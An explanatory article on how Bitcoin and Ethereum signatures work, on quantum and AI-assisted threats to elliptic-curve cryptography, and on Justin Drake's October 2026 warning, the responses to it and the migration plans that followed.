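# Justin Drake's AI warning and the plans to replace Bitcoin's and Ethereum's signatures

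## How Bitcoin and Ethereum signatures work, and why they were already due for replacement

Bitcoin and Ethereum, the two best-known cryptocurrencies, each run on a network of computers that keep copies of a public ledger, the blockchain, which records who holds which coins. To spend coins, the holder attaches a digital signature to a payment order, and the computers on the network, called nodes, check the signature before they record the payment. Both networks use the elliptic curve digital signature algorithm, or ECDSA, whose security depends on a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly on an ordinary computer. Cryptographers have known since the 1990s that a large quantum computer could solve it, so developers on both networks were already preparing for new signatures when Justin Drake, a researcher at the non-profit Ethereum Foundation, which supports Ethereum's development,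 warned in October 2026 that AI-driven mathematics might break ECDSA before quantum computers did.

### Keys, signatures and addresses

A wallet program creates an account by picking a random whole number, the private key, from roughly 2^256 possibilities. It uses this key to compute a public key, which the owner can show to anyone. The calculation is easy, but as far as anyone knows, reversing it is infeasible. A signature proves that the signer knows the private key without revealing it.

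The arithmetic is short enough to follow; Cobo, a wallet company, sets out the same steps. Write d for the private key, G for a fixed point on the curve that all users share, n for the number of points on the curve, and Q = dG for the public key. The wallet boils the payment order down to a number h, picks a fresh random number k, and computes the point kG, whose horizontal coordinate becomes r. It then computes

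s = (h + r·d) / k, working modulo n,

and the pair (r, s) is the signature. A node that has the order, the signature and the public key computes (h/s)G + (r/s)Q. Because Q is dG, that sum works out to kG again, and the node accepts the payment if the horizontal coordinate matches r. Anyone who alters the amount or the recipient changes h, and the check fails. The wallet must keep k secret and never use it twice: two signatures with the same k give an onlooker two equations in two unknowns, and d follows.

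Whoever learns d can sign as the owner, and no node can tell the difference. A bank might reverse the transfer. Blockchains tend to offer no such recourse, so a single forged signature can mean an unrecoverable theft, as Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, a white paper from Google's quantum computing group that Drake co-authored.

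An attacker could take more than one person's coins, because many smart contracts, the programs that run on Ethereum, accept commands signed with an administrator's key. Project Eleven, a quantum-security company, describes an attacker who recovers such keys, swaps in malicious code and drains the contract's reserves, with every step looking valid on the ledger. The Ethereum Foundation's *Post-Quantum Ethereum* names theft and impersonation as the realistic failure, rather than the rewriting of settled history. Project Eleven allows for one extreme case, in which the attacker recovers the keys of a supermajority of validators, the participants who vote on Ethereum's blocks, and so decides which version of the ledger becomes final. Replacing ECDSA alone would leave two other elliptic-curve tools in place: BLS, the scheme validators sign with, which lets the network merge many signatures into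 one, and the KZG commitment, which Ethereum uses to check large blocks of data.

### The discrete logarithm problem and 128 security bits

ECDSA on both networks uses a curve called secp256k1, whose equation is y² = x³ + 7, according to DevPath's *The Elliptic Curve secp256k1*. Bitcoin's newer Schnorr signatures use the same curve, according to the RustCrypto software library's documentation, *secp256k1 (K-256) elliptic curve*, so a method that broke the curve would break them too.

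Two points on such a curve can be added by drawing a straight line through them, finding where it meets the curve a third time, and reflecting that third point across the horizontal axis. Cryptographers use the same rule with whole-number coordinates that wrap round at a very large prime, so the smooth curve becomes a scatter of about 2^256 points. The public key dG is the sum of d copies of G. A computer can calculate it quickly even when d has 78 digits, by doubling G at most 255 times to get 2G, 4G, 8G and so on, then adding up the multiples it needs.

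Recovering d from G and Q is called the elliptic curve discrete logarithm problem. The multiples of G are scattered in no visible order, so a guess for d that is off by one looks no better than one that is off by a trillion.

The best general attack, the rho method, finds d without trying every key. It computes points of the form aG + bQ for many different choices of a and b until two choices give the same point, which yields an equation in which d is the only unknown. A repeat turns up early for the same reason that two people in a room of 23 probably share a birthday, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of people. SafeCurves' *The rho method*, a page from a reference site on choosing curves, gives the average number of additions as 0.886 times the square root of the number of points. That is about 160 additions on a toy curve with 32,768 points, and 2^127.8,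 or some 3 × 10^38, on secp256k1.

Cryptographers measure the difficulty of such an attack in security bits, where t bits means about 2^t basic operations. Taking the square root halves the exponent, so a 256-bit curve has only about 128 bits of security. The industry group that specified secp256k1 sized its curves by this rule. DiSSECT's *SECG*, an entry in a database of standard curves, lists a prime of 2t bits for nearly every security level t in the group's standard.

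SafeCurves estimated in 2013 that performing 2^90 additions in one year would draw hundreds of gigawatts of power with the best chips of the time. Breaking one secp256k1 key takes about 240 billion times as many additions. Attacking many keys together reduces the work per key, since breaking a million takes only about a thousand times as many additions as breaking one, but the first key still takes the full number.

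All these figures describe the best published attack, and nobody has proved that a better one cannot exist. A proof that no efficient method exists would also settle P versus NP, the most famous open question in computer science, so users of ECDSA cannot expect such a proof soon. They rely instead on a hardness assumption, an unproved belief that the problem takes too long to solve. Babbush and colleagues also call it an assumption. The long record of failure to find a much faster attack is good evidence for it, but that record covers only the ideas people have had. Daniel Shanks introduced square-root attacks in 1971, and by SafeCurves' count, the best attack four decades later still needed more than half as many additions as his.

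Mathematicians have found whole classes of curve on which discrete logarithms take noticeably fewer steps than the square root, and standards bodies avoid the classes they know of. BN254, a curve widely used for cryptographic proofs on Ethereum, was rated at 128 bits of security when many software libraries adopted it. IETF's *Pairing-Friendly Curves* (2026), a draft from the internet's standards organisation, puts its security at 100 bits at most, because an attack published in 2016 exploits the special structure that makes the curve useful. In *A security warning about the BN254 curve*, published in December 2026, Drake and Sanso told users to treat it as insecure even against ordinary computers, but said that coins in ordinary wallets were not affected. BN254's history shows how far a security rating can fall after engineers have built on a curve, but it is not evidence of a weakness in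 secp256k1, which lacks the structure behind the 2016 attack.

### Hash functions

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, the hash. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing a single character gives a hash that looks unrelated. Bitcoin wallets use a hash function called SHA-256 to produce the number h in a signature, and Ethereum wallets use one called Keccak-256.

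Reversing a hash means finding an input that produces a given output. An attacker has much less structure to exploit here than on an elliptic curve, where points can be added together. The rho method depends on that addition, because it works by combining G and Q and comparing the results. Hash function designers try to leave no such structure by mixing the input over many rounds, so that no attack is faster than guessing inputs and checking each one. This is also a hardness assumption, and no one has proved it for any hash function in use.

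Both kinds of problem protect an Ethereum account. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin explained in *How to hard fork to save most users' funds* (2024) that elliptic-curve multiplication turns the private key into the public key, and a hash turns the public key into the address, the string people send coins to. The address is the last 20 bytes (160 bits) of the Keccak-256 hash. By Project Eleven's figures, someone who sees only the address would have to try about 2^160 keys to find one that fits, far more than the 2^128 steps needed to recover a private key from a public one.

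The hash gives this protection only while the public key is hidden. An Ethereum address that has never signed a transaction shows only a hash. But anyone can compute an account's public key from one of its signatures, and the network's software does so routinely. After the first transaction, the account's safety therefore depends on the discrete logarithm problem alone.

### What quantum computers would change

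Shor's algorithm, which the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994, uses the same sums aG + bQ as the rho method. Since Q is dG, raising b by one and lowering a by d leaves the sum unchanged. The sums therefore repeat in a regular pattern, and the spacing of the pattern is the private key. An ordinary computer has to find a repeat by chance. A quantum computer can evaluate the sums for all values of a and b in one combined state, then extract the spacing through interference, in which quantum states reinforce and cancel one another. The work grows as a modest power of the key's length, whereas the rho method's work doubles with every two extra bits, so longer keys would delay a quantum attack only a little.

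Babbush and colleagues estimated what a machine would need to do this to secp256k1. One version of their design uses at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates. A logical qubit is an error-corrected unit made of many physical qubits, and Toffoli gates are the three-qubit operations that account for most of the running time. They estimated that a superconducting machine would need fewer than half a million physical qubits, nearly 20 times fewer than earlier estimates, and would run for about 23 minutes. Fearing misuse, they withheld the circuits and instead published a cryptographic proof that they have a working circuit for the most resource-intensive step. Gate estimates have since fallen further, and *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026), from November, cites one of 40 million gates with about 1,450 logical qubits.

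Existing machines are nowhere near this. The guide *Post-quantum cryptography on Ethereum* describes current hardware as having a few thousand noisy physical qubits. In spring 2026, Brave New Coin's *Quantum Computer Breaks Tiny Bitcoin-Style Key* reported that a researcher had recovered a 15-bit elliptic-curve key on publicly accessible quantum hardware. Such a key has only 32,768 possible values, which a laptop can try in a moment.

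The relevant quantum method against hashes is Grover's algorithm, which searches N possibilities in about √N steps. It would cut the search behind an Ethereum address from 2^160 steps to 2^80, but this is a less serious loss than it sounds because the steps have to run one after another. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda notes that Grover's speedup does not parallelise and that mathematicians proved the algorithm optimal long ago. He takes 2^64 as the number of logic gates that current ordinary computers can run in sequence in a decade. At that pace, 2^80 steps would take more than 600,000 years, even if each step needed only a single gate. Splitting the search among a hundred machines would make it only ten times faster.

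### Plans before October 2026

The two main families of replacement are hash-based and lattice-based signatures. The security of a hash-based signature depends only on a hash function, while that of a lattice-based signature depends on hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions. In August 2024 NIST, the American standards agency, issued a standard for each family, SLH-DSA for hash-based signatures and ML-DSA for lattice-based ones. It expects to disallow ECDSA by 2035.

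Developers on both networks were already preparing for Q-Day, the day a quantum computer can first break the public-key cryptography in use. The Block's *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (2026) reported in September that an advisory board convened by the exchange Coinbase had counted roughly 7 million bitcoin behind exposed public keys, though the board stressed that no existing quantum computer could take them. Nobody in this discussion expected an attack soon, but developers were under pressure because a migration takes a long time. Ethereum alone has hundreds of millions of accounts to move. Early in 2026, the Ethereum Foundation's post-quantum team noted that most engineering roadmaps placed a capable machine in the early to mid 2030s, and warned that a rushed switch to immature cryptography can introduce more risk than it removes.

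By September, the Ethereum Foundation's *EF Protocol* (2026) had set December 2029 as the target for making Ethereum quantum-resistant throughout, from users' payments to validators' votes and the checking of data. It told developers to plan for Q-Day as early as 2030 and called that assumption "deliberately aggressive", since most credible estimates were later and the day might never come. The Foundation's protocol staff would treat the deadline as non-negotiable until at least January 2027, when they planned to review progress in quantum computing with outside experts.

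## The warning of 7 October 2026 and the evidence for it

On 7 October 2026 Justin Drake wrote on X that AI-driven mathematics might break the elliptic curve cryptography behind Bitcoin and Ethereum before quantum computers do. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which OpenAI had released the day before, prompted the post. Drake presented the break as a possibility to prepare for, said it could come within months only "in the worst case", and told holders not to rush. As a precaution he proposed bunker mode, in which holders would gradually move their coins to fresh addresses, starting with the largest custodians.

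Some of the coverage left out Drake's hedges. *Initiate 'bunker mode' to protect crypto from AI, says Justin Drake* (Wise, 2026), an article on the crypto news site Protos, reported that Drake had predicted a break within months and saw it as essentially inevitable. That prediction would need evidence that somebody is close to an attack. Drake's actual claim needs less evidence, because a small chance of losing billions of dollars can justify some preparation. Vitalik Buterin, who took the claim in this weaker sense, replied the same day that he did not "recommend anyone scramble to move their funds to new wallets today", but that people should take the risk from AI-accelerated mathematics seriously.

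Laid out in steps, Drake's argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems now overturn mathematical beliefs that experts have held for decades.
2. The security of ECDSA rests on a belief of this sort, namely that nobody can compute discrete logarithms on secp256k1 in a feasible time.
3. Elliptic curves have rich algebraic structure that an undiscovered attack might use, whereas designers build hash functions to have as little structure as they can.
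4. A classical break of ECDSA could therefore come before Q-Day.

Nobody disputes that ECDSA depends on an unproved hardness assumption. People disagree about how relevant AI's recent record in mathematics is to that assumption, and about whether the structure of elliptic curves is a weakness.

### The mathematical results of 2026

Drake had many recent examples of AI advances in mathematics to draw on. In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Over the summer OpenAI followed with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, in which each result resolved a long-standing open problem or made substantial progress on one. An internal version of its next model, Astra, produced the results. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves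 Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that the computing for all ten solutions would cost a customer roughly $2,000. When OpenAI released Astra in September, Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) listed lattice cryptography among the fields in which the model had produced results. Anthropic and Google had also reported advances.

The closest parallel to a break of ECDSA came on 5 October, two days before Drake's post. "Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP", a paper by the theoretical computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, refuted two standard hardness assumptions. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which they then simplified and strengthened.

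The 3SUM problem asks whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) asks for the length of the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points. Standard methods take about n² steps for the first and n³ for the second. For decades researchers failed to lower either exponent, and they came to assume that nobody could. They used these assumptions to argue that many other problems must also be hard.

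The 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses resemble the assumption behind ECDSA more closely than Erdős's unit distance conjecture does. Erdős's conjecture was about which arrangements of points exist, while the two hypotheses were about how long a computation must take. The main reason to believe them was that capable people had looked for faster methods and failed. People trust that the elliptic curve discrete logarithm problem is hard for the same reason. An AI model has now shown, twice in one paper, that this kind of evidence can mislead.

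How often it misleads is less clear, because OpenAI described its ten results as a selection, and a list of successes doesn't show how many problems the models failed to solve. Intelligence agencies and thieves have also had strong reasons to look for a shortcut to discrete logarithms on elliptic curves, while few people outside universities had any reason to look for one in 3SUM. So the record of 2026 is a good reason to stop treating old assumptions as settled, but it doesn't give a probability that this one will fail or a date when it might.

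### Why a refuted hypothesis may give no usable attack

The 3SUM exponent fell from 2 to 1.9992, and the shortest-paths exponent from 3 to 2.9995. The new 3SUM method therefore reduces the work on a list of n numbers by a factor of n^0.0008. For a billion numbers, that saves about 1.6 per cent, even on the generous assumption that a step of the new method takes no longer than a step of the old one. The list would need about 2^1250 entries to halve the work, and the observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms. For shortest paths in a network of a million points, the saving is about 0.7 per cent.

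These tiny gains still refute the hypotheses, which ruled out any fixed reduction in the exponent, however small. The hypotheses concern how the work grows as the input grows without limit. But secp256k1 has a fixed size, so only the number of steps at that size matters to a thief.

The same arithmetic applies to ECDSA. The rho method takes roughly N^0.5 steps, where N, the number of points, is about 2^256 for secp256k1. Lowering that exponent in the same proportion as the 3SUM result, from 0.5 to 0.4998, would be a historic discovery to theorists, but it would reduce the security of secp256k1 only from 128 bits to about 127.95. Reducing it to 80 bits would require an exponent of about 0.31.

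Even a much larger improvement in the exponent can be useless in practice if it appears only for enormous inputs, or if each step takes a great deal of computation. Computer scientists call such methods galactic. The quantum algorithms for structured lattices that Anthropic published on 30 November are a recent example. Ryan (2026), writing for the security firm Trail of Bits in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that they help only at sizes far beyond those in the standards.

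Drake argues in response that the first version of an attack is usually improved, because cryptanalysts have historically reduced the constants that determine how much computation it needs, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Justin Drake Says AI Could Weaken Cryptography Within Months* (2026). The record on elliptic curves is mixed. The 2016 attack removed at least 28 of BN254's 128 bits of security, but the general square-root attack has hardly improved since 1971. If an AI system produced a theoretical advance on elliptic curves, Ethereum's developers could not predict from these precedents how much it would be improved. They would have to work out how much computation it would take to break a 256-bit curve.

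### Structure in curves and in hash functions

Drake singles out what he calls algebraic cryptography as especially exposed to AI, including elliptic curves, lattices and isogenies (maps between elliptic curves). The reasoning is that an attack has to exploit some regularity, and these systems have a great deal of it. Engineers cannot remove it because checking a signature depends on the same point addition that the rho method uses.

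secp256k1 also has a GLV endomorphism, a shortcut for computing certain multiples of a point that most standard curves lack. EconoTimes reports that Drake pointed to this feature. It makes wallets and nodes faster, but it might also help an attacker. The best published use of it against secp256k1 reduces the work of an attack by less than a factor of two. BN254 is the more worrying example, because its special structure did make an attack possible.

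RSA, an older system that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, has much more exploitable structure than an elliptic curve. An attack called the number field sieve makes factoring so much faster than brute force that an RSA key needs 3,072 bits to match a 256-bit curve. Nobody has published a comparable attack on well-chosen elliptic curves, although cryptographers have studied them since the 1980s. This fits Drake's ranking of the likely targets, which puts RSA first, then discrete logarithms in finite fields (ordinary modular arithmetic), then discrete logarithms on elliptic curves. The lack of a comparable attack also suggests that rich structure does not guarantee one. Elliptic curves became popular because they seem to lack the structure that helps attackers break RSA.

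Hash functions have also failed. MD5 and SHA-1 were once widely used, and human researchers learned to produce collisions for both, meaning two inputs with the same hash. But nobody has found a practical way to reverse either function, which is roughly what a thief who sees only a fresh address would have to do. Drake's contrast is therefore reasonable as a matter of degree. If AI systems are good at finding hidden algebraic relations, a function designed to destroy such relations is probably safer.

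### The replies

Several specialists addressed the evidence. Yehuda Lindell, a cryptographer at the exchange Coinbase, saw no sign that anyone had weakened elliptic curve cryptography. Lucien Bourdon of Trezor, which makes hardware wallets, found no attack on ECDSA in the published papers. Both were describing the present, while Drake's claim was about what might come, so all three could be right. Their replies do count against the stronger version in the headlines, because a break that was visibly on its way in October would probably have produced partial results on smaller or weaker curves, and neither man reported any.

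Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, feared the loss of all public-key cryptography, not only ECDSA. A network that lost only ECDSA could switch to another kind of signature. But web browsing and messaging depend on two strangers being able to agree on a secret key over an open line, which they could no longer do without any public-key encryption. Signatures would be easier to save because they can be built from hash functions alone.

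Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematical cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, described the mechanism more modestly. He told Newsweek's Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, that the best known attack determines how secure a system is, and that AI might find an improvement that would take human researchers years. On this view, AI speeds up cryptanalysis, so security margins chosen with human progress in mind are smaller than they look.

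### OpenAI's silence

Drake also found OpenAI's silence on the subject suspicious. He reasoned that if its models could solve so many famous problems, the company had presumably tried them on cryptography too and might be keeping quiet about what they found.

Silence is weak evidence, however, because researchers seldom announce that they tried to break a cipher and failed. If a laboratory with an attack would certainly keep quiet, and one without an attack would keep quiet nine times out of ten, then silence raises the odds of an attack by only about 11 per cent. A chance of 1 in 100 would become about 1.1 in 100. OpenAI also had not avoided cryptography altogether, since one of Astra's results in September concerned lattices.

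On 30 November, Stephanie Palazzolo and Amir Efrati reported in *The Information* that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had recently told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solution might break cryptography. He listed integer factorisation, discrete logarithms and lattice problems among them. He warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet", a remark int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) quotes from the article. The report leaves unclear whether he gave the order because of a discovery or to prevent one.

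Two days later, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's cyber office confirmed in a joint statement that AI companies had told the American government about unpublished discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that the agencies spoke of several companies and saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

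So Drake was right that laboratories had unpublished findings about cryptography. This does not show that he interpreted the silence in October correctly, because nobody has said when the companies made these discoveries, which company made which, or whether any of them concerns secp256k1.

Silence has since become even harder to interpret. Reuters reported on 6 December that the NSA had already shut down the laboratories' AI research on cryptography. The agency had also proposed requiring security clearances for any further work and seeing the findings first. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that, as he understands it, the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy. Under those conditions, a company with an attack would behave the same way as a company without one, so Lindell's and Bourdon's observation that the published papers contain no attack is weaker evidence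 that none exists than it was in October.

### Drake's later forecasts and his scale of security bits

Drake became more specific as the autumn went on. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Flags AI Risk to Bitcoin, Ethereum Security* (2026) reported that by the end of November he was saying attacks run on ordinary computers might appear in 2027 or 2028. That window is earlier than 2030, the Ethereum Foundation's planning date for Q-Day, but later than the worst case in his October post. The two statements are compatible, because the November window is the range he thought most worth planning for.

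He also set out what a partial break would mean. The table lists the four levels given by EconoTimes and the reduction in work that each implies.

| Security bits | Work compared with today | Who could attack, in Drake's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | the same | nobody; this is today's rating |
| 100 | about 270 million times less | still nobody, including nation states |
| 80 | about 280 trillion times less | possibly a nation state |
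| 60 | about 3 × 10^20 times less | anyone with a large cluster of graphics processors |

The upper levels agree with the 2013 SafeCurves estimate that 2^90 additions in a year would take hundreds of gigawatts. An attack at 80 bits takes about a thousandth of that, or hundreds of megawatts, which is what a large data centre draws. An attack at 100 bits takes about a thousand times the 2^90 estimate, which would exceed all the energy humanity uses. Chips have become more efficient since 2013, so today's figures would be lower, but the ratio between the two levels is the same.

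The scale also helps clarify the word "broken", which caused much confusion in December. Cryptographers call a system broken once somebody has an attack that is clearly faster than the designers promised. An attack on secp256k1 that took 2^100 steps would be a break in that sense, but on Drake's scale no government could carry it out. Coins would be no easier to steal the day it was published, but holders would have lost most of their safety margin and would have good reason to move their coins before someone improved the method.

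Drake thought a responsible discoverer could reveal that a break exists and withhold the method. A precedent is the Google white paper he co-authored, which withheld its quantum circuits in this way. By early December, no AI company had published a comparable proof that it had a classical attack on elliptic curves.

### What anyone had published by early December

Nobody had published an advance on the elliptic curve discrete logarithm problem either. On 4 December the security blog int08h wrote that no public paper explained what was happening to P-256 or to elliptic curves in general, and that people had only hints and secondhand reports. P-256, which much of the internet uses, is a standard curve of the same size as secp256k1. On 5 December, in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, the mathematician Cook (2026) was still writing about rumours, although they had gone from vague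 to specific within days.

The public work on elliptic curves from these months addresses other questions. In mid-October Anthropic researchers examined the curves that NIST had published in 2000. Cryptographers had long suspected a hidden weakness in these curves, which were generated from starting numbers, called seeds, that the NSA had supplied. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, judged that the new work removed this suspicion. The December warning about BN254, which Drake wrote with Antonio Sanso, is based on the 2016 attack.

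The case for a hidden attack is therefore indirect and starts with an NSA advisory of 2 December. The agency told operators of sensitive government systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately and to look for algorithms it had not approved. Its examples of these included pairing-based cryptography and elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521. Ethereum uses both kinds, since it relies on the secp256k1 curve and on BLS signatures and KZG commitments, which are pairing-based.

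Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, drew the boldest conclusion. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), he infers that 256-bit curves "are likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", and he thinks RSA and P-384 might serve as a stopgap. He names P-256 and Curve25519, which were constructed in quite different ways. If both are weak, the most natural common cause is their size, so secp256k1 would also be affected.

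The software developer Matthew Garrett is more cautious. His *What do we do with keys?* (2026) points out that the NSA typically recommends only one algorithm in each broad family, so leaving a curve off the list does not in itself mean the agency is calling it insecure. He still found some of the agency's wording slightly odd. Matishak and Martin add that the agency had never approved any of the listed algorithms for such systems, and that it did not call any of them broken or weakened. An agency would publish a list like this if 256-bit curves had failed, but it might also do so if it only wanted old equipment replaced.

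Other hints came from people who had or might have had inside knowledge. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that officials had briefed his firm and called the matter serious. He advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) reports that he then retreated to telling them to follow the NSA's guidelines. The security writer Bruce Schneier reported that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, but reminded readers that cryptographers use "broken" in their own way. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that some experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

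If the inferences about 256-bit curves are right, Drake was wrong to put RSA first among his targets. The NSA allowed 3,072-bit RSA as a temporary measure, and *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) cites the *Financial Times* for the claim that the discovery does not affect RSA. Wang's own theory, that the NSA had known of the weakness for a decade, is speculation. Prince, however, advised people to assume that RSA was affected, though his advice reads as a precaution from someone who would not, or could not, say more.

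On 3 December Drake went well beyond his October post, claiming that AI had already found a better classical attack on elliptic curves and that secp256k1 "can no longer be considered unconditionally safe", according to Basis Desk's *Drake Warns of AI Threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum Curves* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report by the crypto outlet Unchained. He guessed that the attack might lower the curve's security to about 85 bits, and he thought the curves behind BLS signatures and many of Ethereum's proofs were even more exposed. He conceded that nobody had disclosed the attack's running time and called his figures "speculative best guesses". Breaking a key at 85 bits would take 32 times as much work as at 80 bits, a level he had said a nation state could break.

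Neither an AI company nor a government agency had confirmed any of this. Jonas Nick, a cryptographer who works on Bitcoin, called the evidence that 256-bit curves are broken "very thin". Haseeb Qureshi, managing partner of the crypto investment firm Dragonfly, came to think the evidence leaned towards a weakening. But EconoTimes' *Dragonfly Managing Partner Says ECC Migration Timeline Could Be Months, Not Years* (2026) reports that Drake's own confidence and the odds on the betting site Polymarket changed his mind. Bettors read Drake too, so neither is clearly separate from Drake's warning. Schneier's unnamed source and Prince's briefing may be separate evidence, but neither man mentioned secp256k1 or quantified the damage.

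## How a mathematical break would differ from a quantum one

Before October 2026, developers planned when to replace ECDSA based on when a quantum computer might be able to break it. Companies are building quantum computers largely in public, so developers could follow their progress, estimate cautiously when one would be ready and set an earlier deadline. A mathematical break would not need a quantum computer, so it could come sooner, and the same mathematical advances might weaken some of the signatures meant to replace ECDSA. Anyone who takes Drake's warning seriously therefore has to reconsider both the schedule and the choice of replacement.

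### Hardware and attackers

A quantum attacker needs a computer that nobody has built. Google's white paper estimated that it would need fewer than half a million physical qubits, and researchers have since published the designs that Google withheld, or better ones. In June, Schrottenloher (2026) described an open design that needs similar resources in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. A July paper, *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026), describes a design with fewer logical qubits and far more gates. The November paper *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* splits the attack into 102 shorter runs, so errors have less time to spoil each one.

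| Design for breaking secp256k1 | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues, fewest qubits | 1,200 | 90 million |
| Babbush and colleagues, fewest gates | 1,450 | 70 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | about 1,210 | about 72 million |
| *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* | 835 | about 2 billion |
| *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* | 1,246 | 12 million in each of 102 runs |

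By June the largest demonstrations had reached roughly a hundred logical qubits, according to the review *Quantum Horizon* (2026). The number of physical qubits needed for each logical qubit depends on the type of machine. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that a neutral-atom computer could break a 256-bit curve within days using about 26,000 physical qubits, or more slowly with as few as 10,000.

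A quantum computer's speed determines which coins it could steal. Babbush and colleagues calculate that a superconducting computer could do half the work in advance and finish about nine minutes after a public key appeared. Bitcoin adds a block every ten minutes on average, so an attacker would have just under a 41 per cent chance of stealing a payment before the network recorded it. A neutral-atom machine would probably be too slow for that and would threaten only keys that had been visible for some time.

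A mathematical attack would run on computers that already exist. The number needed would depend on how much the method reduced the work. At 60 security bits, the lowest level on Drake's scale, the 2013 SafeCurves estimate implies that doing the 2^60 point additions over a year would draw a few hundred watts, about as much as one graphics card. Finishing in a day would take 365 times as much computing power, which a criminal could rent. Each step of a new method might take more computation than a point addition, so these figures are a lower bound.

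The first owner of a capable quantum computer would probably be a company or a government. In the interview *Ethereum's quantum plan Before Q-Day with Justin Drake* (2025), Drake said a government would more likely use it to spy quietly than to steal coins. A thief would start with the largest addresses, and if each key took days to break, smaller holders would have time to react. They would have much less time after a mathematical break that needed little computing power, because many thieves could use it at once.

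### Warning signs and the 2029 deadlines

Quantum engineers publish their qubit counts and error rates, so outsiders can follow their progress. But Babbush and colleagues warn against waiting for someone to break steadily larger keys. Hardware improves in jumps, and a team that had overcome the main obstacles might quickly go from breaking a 32-bit key to breaking a 256-bit key. They also expect companies to become more secretive, and think a theft on a blockchain could be the first public sign that a capable machine exists.

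The new estimates changed official plans. Google and Cloudflare set 2029 as the year to finish their migrations, ahead of American government targets of 2030 to 2035. *On Quantum Timelines*, published by PQShield, which sells post-quantum cryptography, points out that neither firm was predicting a capable quantum computer by then. In mid-2026, Drake put the odds of such a machine at 10 per cent by 2030 and 50 per cent by 2032, according to BeInCrypto's *5 Quantum Q-Day Takeaways From Top Crypto Security Experts*.

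Some mathematical attacks have come gradually and others suddenly. Cryptographers published a theoretical attack on the hash function SHA-1 in 2005, twelve years before anyone produced a collision. In 2022, two researchers broke SIKE, an encryption scheme based on isogenies, after its underlying ideas had survived about a decade of study. Their program recovered a key in about an hour on a single processor core. Developers who wait for partial results on elliptic curves might therefore get years of notice or none.

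### Showing that a break exists and withholding the method

Anyone can copy a quantum circuit, but a thief would also need a quantum computer to run it. If a mathematical method needed little computing power, anyone who read it could use it. Publishing it could start a wave of thefts, while saying nothing would leave holders with no reason to move their coins. Drake suggests that a discoverer could show that a break exists and keep the method secret while networks migrate. EconoTimes reports that he estimates open models, which anyone can download, trail the AI companies' unreleased models by about nine months, and that he sees this gap as time to migrate.

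His suggestion assumes that the discoverer can convince people without teaching them the attack. This is easy if the attack takes little computation, because somebody else can choose a public key at random and the discoverer can publish the private key. An attack that takes 2^80 steps would require too much computation to demonstrate that way. The discoverer would have to break smaller curves and argue from those, or let trusted experts check the method in private.

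It is harder to assume that people who know a method exists will not soon find it themselves. Google's white paper, which offered a proof in place of the circuits, was a test of this. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the wallet maker Ledger, said of the proof: "What it actually published is the reward function for rediscovering it." Schrottenloher published a matching result about two months after the white paper. More than a hundred people then entered a public competition with their AI agents. Long and colleagues report that by late July the best entry needed less than half the resources of Google's circuit for the main step of the attack, though the two teams counted resources somewhat differently. Drake is also a co-author of the competition's paper.

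The participants were improving a known algorithm and could score each attempt automatically. Someone trying to rediscover a mathematical attack might have less to go on if told only that elliptic curves are weak. But rediscovering Google's circuit did no immediate harm, because no machine could run it. Valsorda (2026), in *A Cryptography Engineer’s Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines*, had predicted in April that others would rederive it before the hardware existed. If a mathematical break stayed secret for two months, holders might have only that long to respond.

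Also, the nine-month figure measures a gap in general ability between two groups of models, not how long a secret would last. A rival company or a government with its own unreleased model could find the method much sooner, and a thief could steal it. But if the discovery took luck, expert guidance or a vast amount of computing, an equally able open model might not repeat it for years. The nine months would also start when the first model became able to make the discovery. If the company spent four months checking the result and briefing officials, five would remain.

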